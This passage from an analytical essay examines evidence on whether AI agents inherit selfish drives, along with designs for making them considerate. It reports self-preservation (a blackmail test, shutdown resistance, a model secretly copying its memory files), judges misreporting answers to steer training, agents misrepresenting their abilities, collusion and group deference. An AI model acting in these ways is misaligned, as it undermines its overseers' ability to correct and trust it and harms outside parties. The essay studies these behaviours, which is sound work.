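Nobody has shown language-model agents evolving outside experiments, but researchers have set up small populations in which selection operates. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran groups of 20 agents for 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Every round, each agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers.

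In two simulated markets, each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. One market fined it 500 for a wrong answer, and the other charged it 1 unit for every token, or fragment of text, it wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose prompt Claude made by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. A comparison group had no payments, and the researchers removed two of its agents at random each round. The table gives averages over ten runs.

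| Rule | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
| Random removal | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

The agents didn't know the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so none of them could have planned to exploit the market. In the market that charged for tokens, an agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. Agents that wrote less lasted longer, but they skipped the working that leads to correct answers, so accuracy collapsed even though the rules didn't reward mistakes.

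Accuracy rose under random removal, but the increase was not statistically significant. It may mean that Claude tends to write prompts that encourage more careful work, which could also explain some of the improvement in the market with fines. Even so, the agents in that market ended up significantly more accurate than those in the comparison group.

The experiment partly supports both sides. Opposite payment rules produced opposite kinds of agent from the same starting point, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. Selection also produced a bad trait that nobody had asked for and no agent had intended, which fits Hendrycks's view. But the trait was giving wrong answers, which is not selfish. To test for selfishness, researchers would need to create a market in which agents could gain by harming others and measure whether the harmful agents spread.

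Programs much simpler than language models have evolved something closer to selfishness. In Tierra, a virtual world, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time without anyone choosing the winners. Parasites evolved, followed by programs that exploited them. Tierra is good evidence that blind selection can produce exploitation in software, but unlike commercial language models, its programs copied themselves from the start.

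Pilgrim and colleagues also describe a 2026 study of language models by Ying and colleagues, in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities, and won more contracts by doing so. Each agent adapted individually, without selection among agents, but selection could act on this kind of advantage.

Selection can also increase cooperation. In 2024, Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a game in which they could give resources to each other. The half that did best in each generation survived and passed on advice to newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those running on GPT-4o. The study had no comparison group without selection, so some of the change may have come from how each model wrote new strategies. Even so, the same survival rule did not make agents on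 both models more selfish.

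## Whether training on human writing passes on human drives

Even if natural selection never acts on AI systems, language models might acquire drives that evolved in people by learning from human writing. Much of that writing is about people haggling, competing, looking after their children and fearing death. A model that can continue such writing might also act on some of the drives it describes.

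### What a model could inherit

Suppose a network is trained on a story in which a sailor learns from a doctor that he has a week to live. To predict what comes next, the network has to learn that people who get such news may beg, lie or put their affairs in order. The same network also learns to continue a story about a mother who gives her food to her children. Learning to predict both stories doesn't make it prefer the sailor's behaviour or the mother's.

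Post-training then makes some of these patterns more likely than others. In situations post-training doesn't cover, the model may fall back on whatever the text makes most likely.

A hare inherits an instinct to run from a fox and needs no story to prompt it, but a text predictor will write a terrified sailor or a calm one depending on the opening paragraph. It would be reasonable to say that a model had inherited an instinct for self-preservation, whether or not it felt fear, if it acted to preserve itself in many unrelated situations without any cue to do so, and gave up some success at its task to survive.

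### Why a model might try to save itself

Suppose an agent is halfway through a job when it learns that its operator will switch it off, and it tries to prevent this. There are three main explanations:

- **Imitation.** The agent continues the text in front of it in the way such texts usually go. If its messages read like a thriller about a threatened AI, it acts like the AI in the thriller.
- **Instrumental reasoning.** The agent wants to finish its job and works out that it can't do so once it is off.
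- **Stable preference.** The agent wants to keep running, whatever its job is.

They predict different results when researchers change one feature of the situation.

| Change | Imitation | Instrumental reasoning | Stable preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another agent will finish the job equally well | Little change if the story stays dramatic | Resistance stops | Resistance continues |
| The names and dramatic details disappear | Resistance falls | No change | No change |
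| The operator makes clear that stopping matters more than the job | Depends on the character | Resistance stops if the agent's goal is to do what the operator wants | Resistance continues unless obedience outweighs it |
| The operator will erase the agent instead of pausing it | May rise, because the story is more dramatic | No change if the job is lost either way | Resistance rises |

A test may fail to detect a weak preference for survival. Suppose the job getting done is worth 1 to the agent and continuing to run is worth an extra *s*. The agent would finish the job with probability 0.8, and its replacement with probability 0.9. If resisting has no other downside, the agent resists only when 0.8 + *s* > 0.9, so *s* must be above 0.1. An agent with an *s* of 0.05 would accept this replacement but resist one exactly as good as itself.

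*Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests for such favouritism by swapping roles. A model has to decide whether a company should upgrade its software, first as the system in use and then as the system that might replace it. If it exaggerates the trouble of switching only when it is the system in use, it is favouring itself. But a model that was only playing a part, such as a loyal employee, might do the same, so the benchmark needs to vary the story as well as the role.

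### The blackmail test of 2025

In 2025 Anthropic published tests of what it called agentic misalignment, in which AI agents act against the people they work for. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes the best-known case. Claude 4 could infer from a set of fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

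Most of the models in these tests resorted to blackmail, corporate spying or something similar when the researchers deliberately removed less harmful options, according to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026). The tests therefore can't show how often a model would choose blackmail if a polite objection might work. The results also fit all three explanations, because the emails read like a thriller, the shutdown would interrupt the model's work, and a model that wanted to survive would have a reason to prevent the shutdown.

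In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) later considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the problem was mostly a gap in that training. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in avoiding harm consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. They think that when the model was put in charge of an email account, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do.

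Two of their experiments support this. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The name shouldn't matter to an agent that only wants to survive or finish its task. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have and on stories about AIs that behave well. This cut its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although they had not written the stories to address blackmail.

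This is good evidence that story-like cues influence the behaviour, but it doesn't prove that science fiction caused it. New stories could improve a model whose bad behaviour came from somewhere else. Claude Sonnet 4 still misbehaved fairly often under its own name, so there may be other causes.

The Next Web (2026) argues that blackmail by a model playing a part does as much damage as blackmail by a model that wants to live. It also reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test. That score is less reassuring for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic had trained both on scenarios similar to the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers suppressed the signals inside Sonnet 4.5 that represent awareness of being tested, its blackmail rate rose from zero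 to about 7 per cent.

### Stories about machines and stories about people

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*, changing the training data from the start. They trained four small language models on data that differed only in how much of it was about AI. The models then answered 4,174 questions, each with a good option and a bad one, such as avoiding shutdown or gathering resources. One set of questions came from articles and the other from textbooks. For two of the models, the researchers added documents that covered only the situations in the article questions. The table shows how often each model picked the bad option before post-training.

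| What the model read | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would pick the bad option half the time, so the results of 45 and 51 per cent may reflect confusion as much as bad character. The added documents about bad AI made no difference on the textbook questions. The effect of the good examples is much more convincing because it is large and carried over to situations the documents didn't cover. It also persisted after post-training. With an added instruction to behave well, the model trained on the good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text.

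These results support the idea that models learn how an AI is supposed to behave from what people write about AI. They provide little evidence about whether models pick up human drives, because Tice and colleagues removed discussion of machines but kept everything about people who fear death or fight over land. Testing the influence of that material would require removing it too, which would be very difficult because so much history, fiction and news contains it.

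### What happens when someone asks an agent to stop

Shutdown tests make it easier to distinguish a wish to finish a task from a wish to survive. Thorstad describes a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked 13 models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would start a program that switched them off. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) found some way to continue between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

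Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the prompt told the models to comply with the shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67 per cent when the prompt added that the models should comply even if this interrupted their task. It fell to 2 per cent when the prompt put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

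Researchers at Google DeepMind then tried further changes with three leading models. Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared when the researchers explained how to comply, and also when they told each model that it was about to be wiped out and replaced by a more capable system. If the models had a strong preference for survival, the second message should have made them resist more. An agent that cares about the work has less reason to object to a more capable replacement.

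Thorstad is sceptical about the wider danger. The study used one task, nothing harmful depended on the outcome, and most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one model out of 13. These are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from it. But the original resistance rates still matter to a company whose instructions may be no clearer than those in the first version of the test.

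*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026), a larger study, tested seven models on more ordinary work. It inserted a request to stop at different points in records of agents doing programming tasks and measured how the models responded. The records came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. The models could check whether each request came from a trusted operator. In 63,000 trials, they failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat.

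The models appeared to resist much more when they couldn't check who had sent the request. The researchers also planted fake requests in files the agents read during their work, and the right response to these was to carry on. The table gives the Terminal-Bench results for four of the models.

| Model | Failed to comply, with a way to check | Failed to comply, with no way to check | Stopped for a fake request |
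|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |

Gemini looks obedient in the middle columns, but it also stopped for most of the fake orders. Fable 5 usually ignored the fake orders and always complied when it could check an order's source. Some apparent self-preservation is therefore probably caution about who is giving the order.

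Resistance also varied with the wording of the request. On SWE-chat, the models disobeyed a plain instruction to stop the task 2.7 per cent of the time, but disobeyed a manager's order to "terminate immediately" only 0.4 per cent of the time. If they were mainly trying to preserve themselves, they should have resisted the second message more. But nearly all of the resistance to the plain instruction came from Qwen, so this comparison mostly reflects one model. In all three collections, the models resisted least when told that someone had cancelled the task. Instrumental reasoning predicts this, because there is no longer any point in finishing, but self-preservation could also explain it, because these messages didn't threaten to switch the agent off.

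When the models gave reasons for carrying on, they mostly doubted the request, put the task first or pointed out that they had nearly finished. In one case Kimi K3 confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine but asked to postpone the shutdown because it had not yet submitted a fix it had made. Many responses gave no reason, and a stated reason may not be the real one. Biyani and colleagues tested only how agents respond to a request, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would count as fully obedient.

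### Preferences about something other than survival

In a 2026 follow-up to Anthropic's blackmail tests, Lynch and colleagues found signs of preferences that persisted despite contrary instructions, though most were not about survival. In one experiment, they asked models to judge whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. Each judge read a record of the other model refusing to do something it considered wrong, such as helping to run a surveillance system, so the correct answer was always no.

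The judges' answers changed with the consequences they were told to expect, even though the records and correct answers stayed the same. When told that answering "no" would help train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer 85.6 per cent of the time. It did so 16.7 per cent of the time when told that answering "yes" would have this kind of consequence for the behaviour described. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74.4 to 3.3 per cent.

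Instrumental reasoning about the assigned task can't explain this, because the task was to label the records correctly. The judges seem to have preferred a future in which models keep refusing such requests. Some of Opus 4.8's reasoning described the training as a change to its own future versions, but other judges objected that it would make AI do harmful things. A person might also lie to protect a principle, but the preference need not come from human writing. Post-training is a more likely source, because models from other companies were presumably trained on much of the same writing and gave the wrong answer far less often (11.1 per cent of the time for GPT-5.5 and 1.1 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro). However, Lynch and colleagues chose topics that Claude models care about, so other models might show the same bias on different topics.

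Gemini 3.1 Pro came closer to defending its own existence in another test. Its instructions were to comply gracefully with a shutdown, and its operator asked it to finish up its work. It first copied its memory files, reasoning that "I can't risk being deleted". When the operator told it to remove the copy, it secretly made another. Wanting to complete the assigned task doesn't explain this well, since the task was to wind everything down. But Lynch and colleagues based the scenario on a widely reported incident with a rogue agent, and they deliberately searched for striking failures. They don't report how often this failure occurred, so the model could have a stable preference or could have acted out a familiar story once.

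A model could also learn to resist shutdown from training examples that don't mention death or shutdown. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to find ordinary-looking training examples that change a model's behaviour in unrelated situations. They produced 6,575 such datasets for eight kinds of behaviour, including resistance to shutdown. Machine learning researchers who read a sample of the datasets predicted their effects correctly 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The study shows that a model can become self-preserving without inheriting human fear, but not how often this happens by accident, because the search was deliberate and began with a very small model.

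### Generosity in the same text

Human writing also contains a great deal of sharing, and language models reproduce it. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested this with games that economists use to study cooperation. In one, four players each have 100 points and choose whether to keep them or put them into a common fund. The fund doubles, and the players share it equally. A player who contributes 100 points gets back only 50 of them, whatever the others do. But if everyone contributes, each player ends up with 200 points, compared with 100 if nobody does.

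The researchers compared models that answer directly with related models that reason at length before answering. They also used a version of the prisoner's dilemma and a game in which the model decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none. Each model played each game 100 times. In the table, the first number is for the direct model and the second is for the reasoning model.

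| Models | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to the fund | Average points given to a partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% | 50, 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% | 47, 30 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% | 49, 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% | 41, 32 |

Making GPT-4o reason had a similar effect. GPT-4o contributed to the fund 96 per cent of the time when it answered directly and 33 per cent when it first wrote out 15 steps of reasoning. Because the model was the same each time, this drop can't be due to a difference in training, as the gap between GPT-4o and o1 could be.

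Groups of reasoning models did worse. Over ten rounds, four copies of GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points and four copies of o1 earned 740. These totals seem to count only what a group gained by cooperating, which could be at most 4,000. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less.

Li and Shirado suggest that training with human raters makes models generous when they answer quickly. They trace the greed of models that reason before answering to methods that researchers first developed for poker, a zero-sum game. The link with poker is speculative. A simpler explanation is that the prompt described the game in terms of earning points but didn't tell the model what to aim for. A model that treats the game as a maths exercise in earning the most points will work out that it should keep them, as a student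 would in an economics exam.

Reasoning doesn't always have this effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained highly cooperative in two of the games when it reasoned, and DeepSeek V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning. The reasoning models didn't become more aggressive in general. When Li and Shirado let players pay to punish someone who had behaved unfairly, o1 punished less often than GPT-4o.

All these models are now old, and newer ones have sometimes cooperated and sometimes not. Claude Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce in the conflict over programming languages, but Anthropic's agents defected together in a repeated prisoner's dilemma even though they could talk to each other. Neither experiment compared the same model with and without reasoning, so neither directly tests Li and Shirado's result.

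Anthropic suggests a reason for this unevenness. People developed norms, reputations and ways of settling disputes over thousands of years, and models have "inherited the content of that history" without necessarily acquiring the disposition to act on it. A model may be able to explain why a group should listen to a lone dissenter and still fail to speak up when it is the only one who disagrees.

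In an Anthropic experiment that tested something close to this, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that, when pooled, pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of the other models only 17 to 36 per cent.

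These agents had no conflicting interests, so selfishness can't explain their failure to combine what they knew. But groups of people make the same mistake. They too tend to discuss what everyone already knows, and members tend to drop a fact only they know once the others seem to agree. The result is therefore weaker evidence that models lack a disposition people have.

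## How agents can be designed to weigh the interests of others

GPT-4o's generosity mostly disappeared when it reasoned before answering, so a designer who wants a considerate agent can't rely on what the model learned from human writing. The designer could instead make how well other agents do part of the agent's goal.

### Adding another agent's payoff

Suppose an agent multiplies another agent's payoff by α, its other-regarding weight, adds the result to its own payoff, and chooses the action with the highest total. An agent with an α of 0 is selfish, and one with an α of 1 values the other agent's payoff as much as its own. The table shows the testing agent's totals in the prisoner's dilemma over the company's server.

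| Testing agent, sales agent | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, cooperates | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Defects, cooperates | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cooperates, defects | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Defects, defects | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

If the sales agent defects, the testing agent gets 5α by cooperating and 1 + α by defecting, so cooperating is at least as good once α reaches 1/4. If the sales agent cooperates, the testing agent gets 3 + 3α by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so cooperating is at least as good once α reaches 2/3. When α is 2/3 or higher, the testing agent therefore never does better by defecting.

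With a weight between 1/4 and 2/3, such as 0.5, each agent does best to cooperate if the other defects and to defect if the other cooperates. Two equally considerate agents can therefore settle into one taking most of the memory every night while the other gives way.

The agents can cooperate and still have distinct goals. With an α of 0.7, the testing agent's total is 5 if only it defects and 3.5 if only the sales agent defects. The sales agent ranks these two outcomes in the opposite order, yet both agents cooperate. They rank every outcome the same way only when α is 1.

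A weight can also determine how an agent shares something. Suppose it divides 10 units, keeping *a* and giving away *b*, and maximises

ln *a* + α ln *b*

Suppose an agent divides 10 units, keeping *a* and giving away *b*, to maximise ln *a* + α ln *b*, where α is the weight it gives to the other's interests. The natural logarithm, ln, makes each extra unit worth less than the one before. At the best division, the last unit kept is worth as much to the agent as the last unit given away, so 1/*a* = α/*b*. The agent therefore keeps 10/(1 + α) units, which is 8 when α is 0.25 and 5 when α is 1. If it maximised *a* + α*b* instead, it would keep all 10 at any weight below 1, because each unit given away would lower the total by 1 and raise it by only α. The same weight can therefore make an agent generous or have no effect, depending on how quickly extra units lose value.

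The weight is meaningful only if both payoffs are in the same unit, such as dollars or hours of delay. Measuring the sales agent's payoffs in a unit a tenth of the size would make the numbers ten times larger and give them ten times the influence on the testing agent. An agent that reports its own payoffs could likewise gain influence by exaggerating them.

### How much weight a group needs

Selfish agents can produce the same incentives by agreeing to share what they earn. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, calculate the largest share each agent can keep for cooperation to be its best choice. On the server, the limit is 60 per cent. An agent that defects against a cooperator then keeps 3 of its 5 points, no more than it would get if both cooperated. Keeping 60 per cent and handing over 40 is equivalent to an α of 0.4/0.6, or 2/3.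 The agents would have good reason to agree, since their payoffs would rise from 1 to 3 each, but they need a currency that both value and someone to enforce the deal.

An agent doesn't always have to share its reward with everyone. Willis and colleagues describe three players in a ring, where each player's cooperation helps only the next one. If each player shares equally with both others, it can keep at most 60 per cent of its reward. If each shares only with the player whose actions affect it, it can keep 75 per cent.

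In more complicated situations, researchers have to find the necessary weight by experiment. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained seven small neural networks to harvest apples that grow back more slowly as fewer remain. The agents stripped the trees when they were trained only on their own rewards. The researchers then made them share more and more of their rewards. When each agent counted another's apple as worth a third of its own, the group harvested 295 apples on average. At two-fifths it harvested 540, and giving others more weight than that didn't increase the harvest further.

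In a second game, apples grew only if some agents cleaned a river, and the necessary weight was between 0.4 and 0.5. In one recorded run, an agent cleaned full-time and earned only its share of the apples the others picked.

The test was demanding because these agents started with selfish habits. Agents that had never met others needed slightly less sharing to learn to cooperate. Even with enough sharing, the seven apple harvesters together collected less than a single agent working alone, because they still had trouble coordinating.

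### Rewarding fairness

Designers can also penalise unequal results, which is called inequity aversion. The agent loses points for being ahead of others and for being behind, usually at different rates. Suppose the testing agent loses *q* points for every point by which it is ahead. Defecting against a cooperator is then worth 5 − 5*q*, so cooperating is at least as good once *q* reaches 0.4. If the sales agent defects, cooperating would leave the testing agent with 0 points and a penalty for being behind, so it defects too. This makes it harder to exploit than an agent with an α above 2/3, but two such agents can get stuck defecting against each other.

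Penalising inequality can backfire when the agents' circumstances differ. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two prisoners, one of whom serves five extra years whatever happens because of a previous conviction. If both cooperate by keeping quiet, that prisoner serves six years and the other serves one. If the prisoner with the conviction betrays the other, the betrayer serves five years and the other serves three. The betrayal reduces the gap between their sentences from five years to two, so a penalty for inequality encourages betrayal.

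Demir and colleagues instead judge each agent's result by where it falls between the worst and best results that agent could get. By this measure, when one agent betrays another, the betrayer has done as well as it can and the victim as badly as it can. In games with unequal agents, cooperation emerged faster with their changes than with existing methods.

An agent also needs to know how well others are doing, and outside a simulation it can rarely see their rewards. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, had each agent learn to predict its own reward, then use the same predictor to estimate others' rewards from what it saw happen to them. In the river game, inequity-averse agents using these estimates produced more than agents that saw the true rewards, and their worst-off agent got more than twice as much. In the apple game, agents that saw the true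 rewards produced more, but almost all of the extra went to one agent.

When production was high, one agent often ended up with almost nothing, because some of the necessary work earned no reward. In another game, some agents had to give up reward to pull a lever so that the others could leave a room. Mohamed and colleagues found that the agents shared the lever-pulling more evenly when each kept a record of who had done well in earlier rounds.

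This way of estimating rewards works best when agents have the same goals. If the testing agent judged the sales agent's situation by its own goal, it would count finished tests as a benefit to the sales agent, which only needs its sales figures.

### Training language models to return cooperation

Language models often start out cooperative, but ordinary reward training can make them greedy. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models in repeated two-player games, rewarding each agent only for its own score. Models from every family they tried ended up playing greedily.

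In one of the games, two agents divide ten coins each round. Each gets a secret rock, paper or scissors hand. The agent with the winning hand values every coin at 10 points, and the other values every coin at 1. They exchange messages and then say at the same time how many coins they want. Over many rounds, both do best if they tell the truth and all the coins go to whoever values them more, which would earn each agent an average of 50 points a round.

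The researchers also trained some agents on the sum of both players' rewards, which is equivalent to an α of 1, and others with a method called Advantage Alignment. The table gives average points per round.

| First agent and second agent | First agent's points | Second agent's points |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum-trained and sum-trained | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Sum-trained and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
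| Advantage Alignment and Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and sum-trained | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The sum-trained agents did almost perfectly with each other but very badly against greedy ones. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gained somewhat less from cooperation but were much better protected against greedy agents.

Ordinary training makes an action more likely if it led to a better result than expected for the agent. Advantage Alignment also uses how much better or worse than expected the result was for the other player, multiplied by a number that depends on the agent's own recent results. This number is positive if the agent has been doing well and negative if it has been doing badly, so training reinforces actions that help the other player in the first case and actions that hurt the other player in the second.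 The effect resembles an α that rises and falls with the other player's behavior. The method requires both players' rewards during training but not afterwards.

The method isn't yet dependable. Two of the eight training runs still produced greedy agents, and when Piche and colleagues tried it on Olmo 3, a model from a different family, all three runs broke down and the model wrote malformed answers. The last row of the table also shows that the trained agents took advantage of partners that were too trusting. They had learned to return cooperation, which does not require caring how the partner fares.

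Training with varied partners helps, but only when combined with another method, in this case Advantage Alignment. The researchers had agents play some of their games against earlier versions of themselves. In a game about dividing hats, books and balls, the average reward was 111 with these older partners and 83, about the greedy level, without them. The older partners made little difference in the coin game. When the researchers kept the older partners but removed the Advantage Alignment term, every run ended in greedy play. An agent rewarded only for its own score can learn to exploit varied partners as easily as a single kind.

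Agents may also need to practise against partners that try to cheat them. Piche and colleagues trained a small model to play the coin game against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model that they left unchanged and set to reason only briefly. The small model learned to claim the coins by saying that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this. When they instead trained a new agent against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate.

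### Contracts and mediators

Changing the rules of an interaction can make even selfish agents cooperate. For example, the two agents on the server could sign a contract that requires an agent that defects against a cooperator to give the cooperator 3 points. The defector then gets 2 points instead of 5, and the cooperator gets 3 instead of 0. Each agent now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, even though both still have an α of 0.

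A mediator is a program to which agents can hand over their decisions. It might publish a plan that says it will cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. If the sales agent delegates, the testing agent gets 3 by delegating too and at most 1 by acting for itself. If the sales agent doesn't delegate, the testing agent loses nothing by delegating, because the mediator defects for it.

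In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared these arrangements in the prisoner's dilemma and three other games. They used six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and told each to maximise its own points. The models themselves proposed and voted on the contracts and mediators. In the table, 0 per cent is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 per cent is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows results for a simulated population in which models that earned more became more common.

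| Arrangement | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| New partners whose past play is visible | 23–32% | Not measured |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without an arrangement, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. The rules also determined which kind of agent did well, so selecting for the highest earners reduced cooperation in the original games but made it almost universal under three of the arrangements.

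Reputation had a surprisingly weak effect. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. Adding information about how partners' earlier partners had behaved didn't help either, since the 23 per cent result came from the version that included it.

Contracts and mediators can fail too. GPT-4o and a small Qwen model often didn't use the mediator, and universal defection remained a stable outcome under all the arrangements. The games written for the experiment enforced contracts automatically, but a real contract would need a way to detect defection and collect the payment. Agents would also have no reason to cooperate on anything the contract left out.

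### Quotas, planners and arbitration

An outside authority can also impose rules without waiting for the agents to agree. In the GovSim fishery, for example, a quota could limit each agent to its sustainable catch of 10 tons. But an agent that exceeds its quota keeps the whole extra catch, while everyone shares the loss of future fish. Willis and colleagues remark that real fishing quotas often fail because the temptation to overfish remains, and suggest that countries could exchange a proportion of their fishing profits instead.

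An operating system can enforce a quota on each agent's memory, but equal quotas can waste resources. If the testing agent can use eight units of memory and the sales agent needs only two, a limit of five each leaves three units idle. Quotas can also be set too high for everyone to survive. Rehm's fishing agents could pass laws that bound them all, but the laws hardly helped once the lake had shrunk.

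A more flexible authority could adjust the agents' rewards as they learn. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* tested a planner that observed simple learning agents and gave them extra rewards or penalties, which it chose by predicting how they would change each agent's next step of learning. The agents learned to cooperate in games where they would otherwise have learned to defect. In some games they kept cooperating after the researcher switched the planner off, but in others they needed continued intervention, although the extra rewards shrank over time. The planner was designed to maximize total reward, but one with a different goal could use the same method to steer agents towards worse outcomes.

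An arbitrator decides only after a dispute has arisen. The company could have a scheduling program take requests from both agents on a busy night and decide whose job goes first. The program would need to know how much memory each job requires and how urgent it is, and both agents would have a reason to exaggerate. The mediators in *CoopEval* avoid this problem because they only need to know which agents have delegated to them, but they follow a plan published in advance, which can't cover disputes that nobody foresaw.

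### Exploitation and loyalty to the principal

A considerate agent may let others exploit it because doing so serves its own goal. With an α of 0.7, the testing agent values cooperating with a defector at 3.5 and defecting in return at 1.7, so it best serves its goal by giving way every night. Its principal gets only the testing agent's own payoff, which is 0 when the agent gives way and 1 when it defects, and would therefore prefer that it defect.

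Language models showed a similar weakness under contracts. In the mixed population, Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned only 56 per cent of the payoff it would have got if everyone had cooperated, while one version of Gemini 3 Flash earned 114 per cent. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games. Claude did better once the models that occasionally defected had become rarer.

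Weighing others' interests can also make an agent disloyal to its principal, even when nobody is cheating. An agent that divides 10 units with an α of 0.25 gives away two of them. If its principal paid for all 10, the principal may never have approved this gift.

In a negotiation over price, it is hard to find a weight that works well. The supplier in the earlier example would accept $1.50 for a bottle, and the shop would pay $2.50. A shop's agent with an α of 1 has no reason to prefer any price in this range, because the supplier loses whatever the shop saves. With an α of 0.9, the agent's total still rises by one cent for every 10 cents it gets off the price, so it has a reason to haggle for the lowest price it can get. Most shopkeepers probably want an agent that bargains for a good price without lying or making threats. A rule against lying would achieve this more directly than a weight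 on the supplier's profit.

### Collusion against people outside the group

Concern for other agents can harm anyone whose interests the agents leave out. In the earlier example, two firms make a product for $1 a unit, and the market price is 13 minus their combined output. If each firm's agent gives the other firm's profit a weight of α, each firm makes 12/(3 + α) units. Raising α from 0 to 1 cuts each firm's output from 4 units to 3, the same as if the firms had formed a cartel. Each firm's profit rises from $16 to $18, but buyers pay $7 a unit instead of $5.

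Giving weight to customers' interests would push the price back down. But if the agents valued a dollar to a customer as much as a dollar to either firm, they would do best to sell at $1, and both owners would earn nothing. A designer therefore has to decide whose interests the agents should consider and how much weight to give them. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their own methods could help agents collude if the agents disregard people outside the arrangement.

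### Deference to a group

Agents can also cooperate because they have learned to do what other agents ask. This is different from giving weight to those agents' interests. An agent could obey a group without caring what happens to its members, or care about them and still refuse when they ask it to join an attack on someone else.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson considers how such deference might have contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. He reports that OpenAI believes "subagent training" played an important role in making its agents defer to one another. In this training, an orchestrator agent divides a large job into parts and assigns them to other agents, called subagents. A subagent rewarded for doing its part well could learn to follow its orchestrator, but it could also learn to follow requests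 from any agent. On a message board full of peers, this broader habit would make it easier for a group to draw an agent away from its own task.

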